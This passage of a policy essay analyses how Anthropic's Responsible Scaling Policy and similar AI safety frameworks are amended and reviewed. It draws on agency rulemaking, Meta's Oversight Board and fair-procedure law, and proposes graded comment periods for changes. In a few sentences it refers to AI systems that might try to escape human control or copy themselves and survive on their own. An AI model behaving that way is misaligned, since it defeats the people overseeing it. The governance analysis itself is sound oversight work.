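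The criticism about authority is the most serious. An evaluator with excellent access can discover that a new threshold is badly designed, but Anthropic doesn't have to show the evaluator a draft or change anything when the evaluator objects. The criticism about closeness is harder to act on, since few people understand these models without having worked alongside those who build them. GovAI suggested in the spring that Anthropic could help create a profession of outside reviewers by committing to work with them, and the October arrangement starts to do that.

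### The annual compliance review

Anthropic also promises to commission a third-party review about once a year to check whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could check whether the board approved an amendment and consulted the Trust, but wouldn't assess whether the amendment was a good idea.

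Even in this limited review, a strict reviewer might find that Anthropic broke its promise to record changes when it left them out of the changelog entry for version 3.0. However, the RSP doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the review or acting on a bad result.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews from adequacy reviews, which assess whether a framework and the way a company applies it are good enough for the risks. It proposes compliance reviews of varying strength. In the weakest version, an accounting firm checks how the company is organised, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the strongest, accountants and technical experts also examine the company's systems, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

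They expect reviews to help even without penalties. Research in other fields has found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't raised with senior managers. But more access creates risks, since reviewers may leak secrets or store them badly. They cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

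### Public officials and shareholders

State attorneys general don't depend on developers. California's attorney general can investigate using subpoenas and ask a court to fine a developer under SB 53. But the standard is whether the company published and followed its framework and justified any material changes. An attorney general who thought a properly published amendment was reckless would have no obvious claim under SB 53. The law also provides for fines but not for restoring the old framework.

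Consumer law offers a slightly different approach. In 2004, the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, but it rented the information to marketers and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The commission alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. In the settlement, Gateway agreed not to apply such changes to information it had already collected unless customers consented.

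States have similar consumer laws. A business that bought access to a model because of its safeguards might complain if the developer weakened them during the contract. But the victims of a biological attack would rarely be customers. Gateway also remained free to change its policy for information it collected in the future.

The EU's AI Office has stronger powers. It can demand documents and test models, and under the AI Act the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the European market. So EU officials can ask whether the safeguards are good enough, not just whether the company followed its own text. But they don't approve amendments in advance, and their power over a model that a company uses only inside its American offices is less clear.

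Shareholders can sometimes sue a public benefit corporation for failing to balance its duties. Under Delaware law, they must own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company like Anthropic, $2 million worth if that is less. A wealthy critic could afford that stake. But the law protects directors who made an informed and rational decision without a conflict of interest, so a board that had properly discussed an amendment would probably win.

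The table compares these reviewers with a court reviewing an agency.

| Reviewer | Independence | Access | Standard | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's board | Limited; includes the chief executive | Full | Directors' judgment, balancing profit and public benefit | Can refuse a change |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | No equity; independent of management | Briefings and reports | Trustees' judgment | Consulted on changes; can replace directors |
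| Risk Report reviewers | No financial interest; social ties possible | Nearly full reports; more for METR | Quality of the risk assessment | Published criticism |
| Annual compliance reviewer | Outside firm, hired by Anthropic | Not specified | Main procedures only | None specified |
| State attorneys general | High | Legal powers to investigate | Whether the developer obeyed the law and its framework | Fines, through a court |
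| EU AI Office | High | Can demand documents and test models | Whether the developer manages serious risks adequately | Fines, required safeguards, withdrawal from the market |
| Court, in a shareholder's suit | High | Evidence from both sides | Whether directors balanced interests rationally | Court order, rarely granted |
| Court, reviewing an agency | High | The agency's record | Whether the agency followed the law and explained itself rationally | Sets the change aside or sends it back |

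### A right to fair procedure

California courts have long required some private organisations to treat people fairly, even when no statute or contract requires it. Professional societies whose membership was important for a career in orthodontics rejected an application from Leon Pinsker, an orthodontist. In 1974, the California Supreme Court held that the societies should have told him why and given him a chance to respond. A decision by such a body had to be "both substantively rational and procedurally fair".

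The same court extended the doctrine to a company in 2000. MetLife, an insurer, had dropped the obstetrician Louis Potvin from its lists of approved doctors under a contract that let it do so without giving a reason. The court held, by four votes to three, that an insurer must follow a fair procedure if it is powerful enough that removing an ordinary, competent doctor would significantly impair the doctor's ability to practise in the area. MetLife couldn't use its contract to avoid this duty.

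In *Potvin*, the court overrode a term that reserved complete discretion to a private business with great power over people's lives. But the right it applied protects a particular person from losing access to something economically important, which limits its use to critics of AI companies. Someone who faces a slightly higher risk of dying in an epidemic hasn't been expelled from anything, and it would be impossible to hold a hearing for everyone who faces that risk.

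Courts have drawn a similar line for governments. In 1915, the US Supreme Court rejected a Denver property owner's demand for a hearing before the state raised all valuations in the city by 40%. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that when a rule affects more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in it and have to rely on their power over those who make it. People outside an AI company have very little of that power, which is a good reason to give them a right to comment. But *Pinsker* and *Potvin* probably don't establish that right.

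The doctrine might help someone a framework excludes. OpenAI, for example, restricts access to its strongest cyber abilities. If security researchers came to need that access to earn a living, a researcher who lost it might be able to demand reasons and a chance to reply.

### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the nearest thing to a private court for company rules. It decides whether particular posts should stay up, and Meta has promised to obey those decisions unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta can decline but must answer publicly within 60 days. BusinessWorld's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* says the Board "operates independently but is funded by Meta".

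On 7 January 2025, Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, cut back its automated detection of violations and announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta's Oversight Board first responded in April, when it decided 11 cases after receiving comments from more than 1,000 people and organisations. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the changes "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and for not saying publicly whether it had checked their effects on human rights beforehand.

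The Board issued 17 recommendations. It asked Meta to assess how the new speech rules would affect groups such as immigrants and LGBTQ people, and to report on its progress every six months. It also wanted Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from the rules because the term wasn't neutral, according to PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025).

Meta had to follow the Board's rulings on the individual posts, including several that Meta had wrongly left up. It did not restore its old rules, and the Board could not make it do so. The January changes did not affect the outcome of the 11 cases, so the Board could raise most of its objections only as advice.

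Meta's Oversight Board can review a policy before Meta changes it, but only if Meta asks. In 2022, Meta asked whether it should keep removing certain false claims about COVID-19, and the Board answered nine months later. In April 2025, the Board said it was ready to advise on fact-checking outside the United States, where Meta hadn't yet ended its programme.

A permanent reviewer may also gradually move towards the positions of the company it reviews. Verfassungsblog's *The Meta Oversight Board in the Trump Era* (2025) argues that the Board was becoming more permissive about harmful speech after Meta's changes. Its members may have changed their minds, or the cases may have been unusual. But the Board judges posts partly by Meta's own rules, so a company that rewrites its rules can also change the standard its reviewer applies to it.

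An AI company could, with little effort, copy the duty to reply to a reviewer's advice within 60 days. The company would find the advice easier to accept if it came before an amendment took effect, instead of three months afterwards as in Meta's case.

### Is publicity enough?

Critics of voluntary review argue that without a remedy, it produces only publicity, which companies can tolerate. Anthropic's case gives them some support. In October 2026, eight months after the company dropped its implied promise to pause, Amodei was still answering public criticism of the change. Mowshowitz reports that he defended it as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size didn't get harsh criticism almost every day. That is a healthy attitude, but it suggests that one more critical review wouldn't have made him reverse the decision.

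Companies may not do everything they publicly promise. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the US government, which had set up no way to monitor them. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights. The scores measure what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024, so some may have kept promises without publishing the evidence. But outsiders couldn't tell whether they had, and without that information publicity can't hold companies to their promises.

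On the opposite view, publicity affects things companies care about. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a bad review could drive away staff a developer badly wants. Anthropic's quick corrections to version 3.0 also show that it will fix mistakes readers point out when the fix is easy.

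The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a harder test. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had already met the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. Anthropic may have been planning the announcement anyway, so the review may not have prompted it. But Anthropic would have found it awkward to keep denying something that a reviewer with so much access considered plausible.

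Publicity also works better when people can see the evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying on evaluators' private judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Readers can accept the verdict of an ordinary audit without seeing every document because the auditor applies known standards. But when researchers still disagree about what the evidence means, other experts can do little to check a verdict if most of the evidence has been removed.

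Publicity is probably enough to get unclear wording fixed, and it may deter changes that a company would be embarrassed to defend. It is much weaker when the company has a strong commercial reason for a change and is willing to accept the criticism. A full veto for outsiders would address this weakness, but it could leave a company stuck with a safeguard that no longer makes sense, and few companies would agree to it voluntarily.

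Letting a reviewer send a change back once would be a reasonable compromise. Anthropic could give this power to the Trust, which the board already has to consult. If the trustees objected to a change that weakened the framework, the old text would stay in force until the board published an answer. The board could then adopt the change anyway. The trustees may not know much about computer security, but they could ask METR.

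In May 2025, for instance, the trustees could have raised the questions Ryan Greenblatt did about the new security exemption. Anthropic would have had to answer them in public before using the exemption for Claude Opus 4. It could then have gone ahead even if the trustees disliked the answers.

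## The cost in time, and faster tracks for some changes

Publishing a draft, taking comments and answering them would delay a change to a safety framework, and the developer would have to follow the old text in the meantime. AI companies already complain about slow institutions. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* and politics to Treebeard, a tree who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Federal agencies often need years to finish a rule, but the comment period is only a small part of that time.

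### Where an agency's years go

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives timelines for 16 significant rules from four agencies in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). The rules took an average of just over four years from the agency's first work to final publication. The fastest, an SEC rule on online forums for shareholders, took eight months. The slowest, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule on the drug labels that doctors read, took nearly 14 years.

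On average, the agencies GAO studied spent about 2.6 years preparing a proposal and another 1.6 years turning it into a final rule. GAO didn't time the comment periods separately, but a 60-day period would make up about a tenth of the second stage and 4% of the total time.

Agencies spend much of the remaining time on work that comes after the comments arrive. Officials at the Department of Transportation told GAO that they needed about a year and a half between the end of a comment period and the final rule. Staff have to answer the comments, revise their analyses and get approval from several layers of managers. Most agencies must also send significant rules to a White House office, which usually reviews both the proposal and the final version and generally has 90 days for each.

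At the time, the SEC didn't have to send its rules to that office, and its four rules took just over a year on average, compared with seven years for the FDA's four. But the SEC's rules may have been easier to write, and 16 rules are too few to separate the causes.

Rules seem to take longer when agencies consult even earlier. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a Public Citizen study, which found that rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years, but averaged over four years when the agency had also asked for views before drafting a proposal. Legal Planet notes that the extra step may have caused the delay, or agencies may have used it mainly for rules that were already difficult.

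### The ossification dispute

Legal scholars disagree about how far procedure causes ossification, meaning that agencies become slow to update their rules or unwilling to try. In the best-known case that it does, *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992), Thomas McGarity argued that courts and presidents had added so many demands to the simple procedure of 1946 that agencies avoided writing new rules and revisiting old ones. An agency that expects a lawsuit commissions more studies, writes a longer explanation, and may look for a way to act without making a rule. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued that the road safety agency NHTSA, after losing in court, wrote fewer safety standards and relied more on recalling defective cars.

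Jason and Susan Webb Yackee tested McGarity's claim on a large set of federal rules in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010). They found little sign that procedural requirements generally stopped agencies from issuing rules or, in most cases, from issuing them in reasonable time. This is good evidence that agencies aren't paralysed, but the data cover only rules that agencies started, not the ones they never attempted, which were a large part of McGarity's complaint.

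McGarity mainly blamed demanding judges and White House review for slow rulemaking. A developer that volunteered to take comments would face neither, so its only delay would be the comment period and the time it needed to write its answers. For most amendments, that should be weeks. The comparison with agencies holds much better for another risk, that a developer might stop trying to improve its framework or put its real rules somewhere else.

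### Anthropic's five versions in 2026

Anthropic put five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The gaps between them were 37, 27, 27 and 43 days. A 60-day comment period would have lasted almost twice as long as the average gap of 33.5 days.

Suppose Anthropic had finished each draft on the day it actually adopted that version, held a comment period, and then adopted the draft unchanged on the period's last day. The table shows when each version would have taken effect. In the last column, Anthropic doesn't publish a new draft until it has adopted the previous one.

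| Version | Actual date | 14 days | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days, one draft at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | 10 March | 26 March | 25 April | 25 April |
| 3.1 | 2 April | 16 April | 2 May | 1 June | 24 June |
| 3.2 | 29 April | 13 May | 29 May | 28 June | 23 August |
| 3.3 | 26 May | 9 June | 25 June | 25 July | 22 October |
| 3.4 | 8 July | 22 July | 7 August | 6 September | 21 December |

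With 14-day periods, Anthropic would have adopted each version before it finished the next. With 30-day periods, two pairs of drafts would have overlapped by three days, which readers could probably have managed. With 60-day periods, readers would have had three drafts open for comment at once in late May, all amending a policy only a month old. If Anthropic had dealt with the drafts one at a time, it would still be waiting in December to adopt its July changes.

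These dates overstate the likely delay. If readers had found the unclear passages in version 3.0 while it was still a draft, Anthropic might not have needed version 3.1 so soon. It could also have combined some of the smaller revisions.

The pace of revisions in the spring of 2026 was also unusual. According to the dates on Anthropic's website, the four revisions from version 1.0 to version 3.0 came an average of 222 days apart. As of 5 December, the company appears not to have amended the policy since 8 July, 150 days earlier. A developer that has just rewritten its whole framework will probably have to fix it several times, after which revisions become less frequent.

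But even a short delay can matter. The new definition of the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research took effect on 8 July, and METR later reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the models it had on 15 July. With a 14-day comment period, the old definition would still have applied on 15 July. Anthropic could have dealt with this by assessing the models under both definitions, and the public would also have learned whether the new wording changed the result.

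Anthropic has already given its customers more notice of a policy change than a 30-day comment period would require. On 8 October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules on what people may do with Claude, which took effect 35 days later, on 12 November. Customers need time to adjust because they have to obey those rules, whereas nobody outside the company has to obey the RSP. But the example suggests that Anthropic can finish a policy five weeks before it takes effect.

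### New models and Amodei's waiting period

A comment period also has to fit between model releases, because developers often discover problems with their frameworks while testing a new model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. It released Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and Zinner notes that the safety documentation for Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, 153 days later. A 30-day comment period fits into either gap, but a 60-day period would have left less than two weeks in the shorter one to read and answer the comments. The gaps would be shorter if every Claude model were counted.

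Anthropic has more time for now. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has stopped releasing new advanced models to the general public while its safety and security measures catch up. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued that companies must slow down and "make wise use of the time we gain". Consulting people about safety frameworks would be one way to do that.

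Amodei more specifically proposes a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period, which it may extend.

Suppose tests on the tenth day of a 90-day wait show that a threshold is badly worded. The developer publishes a new draft on day 20, takes comments until day 50 and answers them by day 65. It then has 25 days left before the model can help with its successor. In a 60-day wait, the same schedule would overrun by five days, so the developer would need to draft or answer a little faster. A 14-day wait would end before the developer had published the draft.

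Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, gives a different reason for considering the 14 days far too short. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI starts rapidly improving itself, and six waits of 14 days add up to only 12 weeks. That would leave society very little time to respond to anything, let alone comment on a policy.

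Even a 90-day wait would cover only some framework changes. Häggström quotes Anthropic as promising that, during the wait, it won't use a new model for research that improves the capabilities of future models. The company could still release the model to customers or use it for other work, so a change that weakened the safeguards on a public release would need its own notice period. Anthropic also calls the wait an experiment, and version 3.4 of the RSP doesn't mention it, so for now the company can shorten the wait without amending the policy.

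According to The Straits Times, Anthropic recently postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That makes it harder to argue that a month's delay for comments would be intolerable. But Anthropic chose that postponement and can end it at any time, whereas a promise to take comments would bind it even when a rival was about to release something better.

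### How developers might avoid the delay

Developers could respond to a slower procedure by making commitments that they would never need to amend. Anthropic has already done something like this because of an internal procedure. Under version 1.0 of the RSP, its board had to approve the tests for dangerous capabilities in advance. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced these tests with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained in the changelog that this was "more practical" than having the board approve the tests, because its best tests changed so often.

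This is a small case of ossification. The tests did need to change, and Anthropic had other good reasons for the new approach, such as the risk that a fixed test would miss a new danger. But outsiders can check whether a company ran a named test much more easily than whether it made a convincing case. If the need for board approval was enough to make Anthropic remove specific tests from the policy, a public comment period might lead it to remove more.

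Developers already prefer vague wording, even without comment periods. In version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic calls lists of required controls for future models "overly rigid" and says it would rather specify the kind of safety argument a developer should make. It took this view even though it could have amended such lists at any time without consulting the public. So opposing comment periods may not keep frameworks specific.

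A developer could also move its commitments into documents that are easier to change. Anthropic keeps its specific safety goals in a roadmap outside the RSP. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) has quite a good record of past goals. One was to build an internal system that would match the outside hackers in its bounty programme at finding jailbreaks. Anthropic completed this goal on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October, but readers can still see the original wording and target date. However, the roadmap's goals aren't firm commitments, and the RSP's rule that the board must approve changes doesn't cover them. A less open company could put the same material in an internal manual that outsiders would never see.

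The procedure could limit this by counting two changes as weakenings: removing a commitment from the framework, even if the commitment moves to another document, and replacing a specific test with a general standard. A developer would then have to take comments before making its framework vaguer. However, no rule about amendments can make a developer write down a promise to begin with. A company that thinks it may need to relax a safeguard in six months could leave it out of the framework, and the public might never learn that the company had considered it.

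A single procedure for every change would also slow improvements. In version 3.2, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve outside reviewers. If Anthropic had used 60-day comment periods and consulted on one draft at a time, the Trust would have waited from 29 April until 23 August for this power, including while Anthropic was preparing its August risk report.

### Hard to change for bad reasons

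Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, thinks a good policy should be hard to change for bad reasons but not for good ones. The RSP was a new kind of document, and he had always expected it to change fundamentally. If Anthropic had made it difficult to amend in 2023, the company might have been stuck with thresholds it couldn't measure and security plans that no longer made sense. GovAI similarly concluded that it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow.

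Critics replied that a company hasn't really committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it wants. A promise to pause is meant to bind the company when pausing becomes expensive. At that point, its leaders will have plenty of reasons, possibly including some good ones, to think the promise was a mistake.

Karnofsky's principle is attractive, but somebody has to decide which reasons are bad. At the moment the developer decides, and it is unlikely to call its own reasons bad. A comment period makes a change harder to justify when the reason is bad, although the developer still makes the final decision. Any change takes 30 days, but the developer has to defend a bad reason to people who understand the subject, and it may lose staff or public trust if it can't.

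A delay does some harm when the old policy is causing problems. Karnofsky thought the implied promise to pause was encouraging Anthropic to understate what its models could do. If so, consulting on version 3.0 for 30 days would have prolonged that incentive. But the previous version had been in force for 286 days, so another 30 would have made little difference. The argument for changing a policy immediately is much stronger when a recent event has made the old text dangerous to follow, and agencies have a special procedure for that.

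### How agencies skip the wait

The good cause exception lets an agency skip notice and comment when they are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". In the ammonia example, the agency wouldn't have to wait 60 days to ban a sensor that had started to explode. It could also correct a misprint without consulting anyone. If it planned to restrict sales of a chemical, it could argue that early notice would lead people to stockpile the chemical.

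Agencies have developed two ways to take comments on rules they issue quickly. An interim final rule takes effect first, and the agency promises to consider comments afterwards. A direct final rule is for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. It takes effect on an announced date unless someone sends a serious objection, in which case the agency withdraws it and starts the normal procedure.

One of the 16 rules in GAO's study, an FDA rule on ozone-depleting substances, was a direct final rule. The FDA published the proposal and the final version on the same day, but it had taken 11 months to prepare them. In testimony to Congress, GAO said that growing use of direct and interim final rules explained some of the increase in final rules issued without an earlier proposal.

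These exceptions are common. In a 2012 report, GAO estimated that between 2003 and 2010 agencies issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a proposal. Agencies cited good cause for 77% of those major rules. Many of these rules were probably urgent or trivial, and Congress had required some of them quickly. But agencies did not always respond to the comments they had promised to consider later. Of the 123 major rules without a proposal that GAO examined, agencies asked for comments on 77 and never published a response for 26 of those. One interim rule, on health insurance for people with existing illnesses, drew 4,627 comments that had received no response by the time of the report.

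Courts sometimes reject a claim of good cause. In 2012, the Environmental Protection Agency used an interim final rule to help Navistar, a truck maker whose engines didn't meet a limit on nitrogen oxides that the agency had set in 2001. The rule let Navistar keep selling the engines if it paid a penalty. Competitors that had spent money to meet the limit sued. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA*, the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the rule because one company's failure to prepare for a limit it had known about for years was not an emergency.

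An AI developer could easily end up in Navistar's position if it published a security standard, failed to meet it in time, and decided shortly before a release that the standard urgently needed amending. Unlike the Environmental Protection Agency, which was dealing with another company, the developer would be granting the exception to itself.

The exception has also become a way to remove rules faster. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to repeal regulations they considered unlawful under ten Supreme Court decisions, and to skip notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it. The White House argued that comments were unnecessary if the law required the repeal. That would be reasonable if everyone agreed on what the decisions required, but people usually don't, and comments are one way for an agency to find out what a decision requires. In one of the ten, *Ohio v. EPA*,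 the agency lost because it had probably failed to answer a comment.

Direct final rules can be misused too, although they have a built-in check. In May 2025, the Department of Energy published a batch of them, including one to drop accessibility requirements for new buildings built with its funding. That change was predictably controversial, and the department postponed the rule after receiving objections.

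### The FDA's two levels of guidance

The FDA's system for guidance may be more useful to AI developers, because guidance is closer to a safety framework than a binding rule is. Guidance tells companies how the FDA currently interprets the law, but they may comply in other ways. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require public comment on guidance, but a separate law has required the FDA to involve the public since 1997.

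The FDA divides guidance into two levels. For Level 1, which covers new interpretations, significant policy changes, and complex or controversial subjects, the agency publishes a draft and takes comments before it finishes the document. For Level 2, which covers existing practices and minor changes, it can use the guidance immediately and take comments afterwards. The agency can also use Level 1 guidance immediately if taking comments first isn't feasible or appropriate, and it did this dozens of times during the COVID-19 pandemic.

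A developer could copy the FDA's system almost unchanged. But that system sorts changes by size, and developers tend to describe their changes as small. Anthropic called its security exemption of May 2025 a minor revision and described version 3.1 in similar words, so it could have put both on the faster track. Sorting changes by whether they tighten or loosen the framework would make this harder, since Anthropic could hardly deny that the exemption reduced the number of people its security standard had to stop.

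### A graded scheme for the five versions

Exchanges can file some rule changes with immediate effect, and homeowners' associations can make emergency rules that expire. A developer could combine these ideas in a short clause:

- Corrections and strengthenings take effect when the developer publishes them. It takes comments for the next 30 days.
- Weakenings take effect after a 30-day comment period, once the developer has answered the significant comments.
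- Emergency weakenings take effect at once but expire after 60 days, unless the developer has completed the normal procedure by then. It can't declare the same emergency twice.
- If the direction of a change is unclear, the developer treats it as a weakening.

The table applies this clause to the main changes in Anthropic's five versions. The dates assume Anthropic would have answered the comments by the last day of the comment period, so the real dates for weakenings might be a week or two later.

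| Version | Change | Direction | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | Adds Risk Reports and a safety roadmap | Strengthening | 24 February |
| 3.0 | Drops the implied promise to pause | Weakening | 26 March |
| 3.1 | Confirms that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit | Correction | 2 April |
| 3.1 | Defines the AI research threshold as doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Probably weakening | 2 May |
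| 3.2 | Gives the Trust new powers over outside reviews | Strengthening | 29 April |
| 3.3 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the changelog | 25 June |
| 3.4 | Requires Anthropic to disclose redactions in public Risk Reports | Strengthening | 8 July |
| 3.4 | Excludes steady or slowing progress from the AI research threshold | Probably weakening | 7 August |
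| 3.4 | Lets a Risk Report leave out developments from the 30 days before publication | Weakening | 7 August |
| 3.4 | Shows the full Risk Report to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance | Mixed | 7 August |

Only version 3.2 would have taken effect in full on time. Each of the other four versions contained at least one change that would have had to wait, so the scheme would save less time than it first appears to. Its main advantage is that the Trust's new powers and the duty to disclose redactions could have taken effect without waiting for the rest.

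The delays would probably have done little harm. The situation Anthropic feared when it published version 3.0 had not yet arisen, so it could have kept its implied promise until 26 March without having to act on it. In April, it would have had to use the stricter reading of the AI research threshold for another month, or explain why that was unreasonable.

The changelog entry for version 3.3 shows why a change should wait when it is unclear whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. In it, Anthropic says the new weapons threshold will "better track the threat model of concern", which could describe either. If Anthropic had known it could adopt a strengthening immediately, it would have had a good reason to say whether this change was one, and to show it by setting the old and new wording side by side.

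Anthropic didn't claim that any of these changes was an emergency. A real emergency might arise if a developer discovered that attackers could steal its models through a monitoring system that its framework requires. The developer should switch the system off that day and publish the change immediately, perhaps without the technical details. It would then have 60 days to repair the system or persuade people that it was no longer necessary. A rival's new release wouldn't normally qualify as an emergency, nor would a deadline that the developer had set itself.

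### Changes that are hard to sort

In version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic stopped promising to show the full Risk Report to all employees with regular clearance, and promised to show it to at least 200 instead. The others get a version with a few redactions. Fewer people can now notice if the company is hiding something from the public. But the report contains sensitive information that any reader could leak, and the company is growing quickly. It isn't obvious whether the gain in security is larger than the loss of internal scrutiny.

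The clause would make Anthropic wait 30 days in this case, which seems acceptable because employees had already been reading full reports. The wait would be worse if the company had just discovered a spy among its staff. Anthropic could then use the emergency track, but it might have to explain publicly why it was in a hurry.

Some revisions weaken one commitment and strengthen another. In version 2.0, Anthropic decided that a model able to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger more testing but wouldn't automatically need stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI research. A developer can split a revision like this by adopting the new threshold immediately and taking comments on the change to the old one. Splitting is harder when the company regards the two parts as a bargain. Anthropic might say that it offered Risk Reports as a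 replacement for its earlier commitments and wouldn't have accepted both sets of duties at once. It would then probably hold back the reports until the comment period ended, so the public would get them a month later.

The scheme could also discourage experiments. If a developer can add a safeguard in a day but needs more than a month to remove it, it may hesitate to try one that might not work. Under this scheme, Anthropic might not have risked adopting safeguards like its 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research. To allow trials, the clause could let a developer adopt a safeguard for up to six months with an end date in the text. The safeguard could then lapse on that date without a comment period, because nobody would have had reason to expect it to continue. The developer would have to give notice to end the trial early.

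People will still disagree about labels, and a developer will tend to see its own changes as corrections. An outsider could object after publication, but by then the developer might have released a model under the weaker text, and it can't undo all the effects of a release. The trustees could instead check the labels before publication. Anthropic already has to consult the trustees on every amendment to the RSP, so it could let them move a doubtful change to the slower track without delaying the others.
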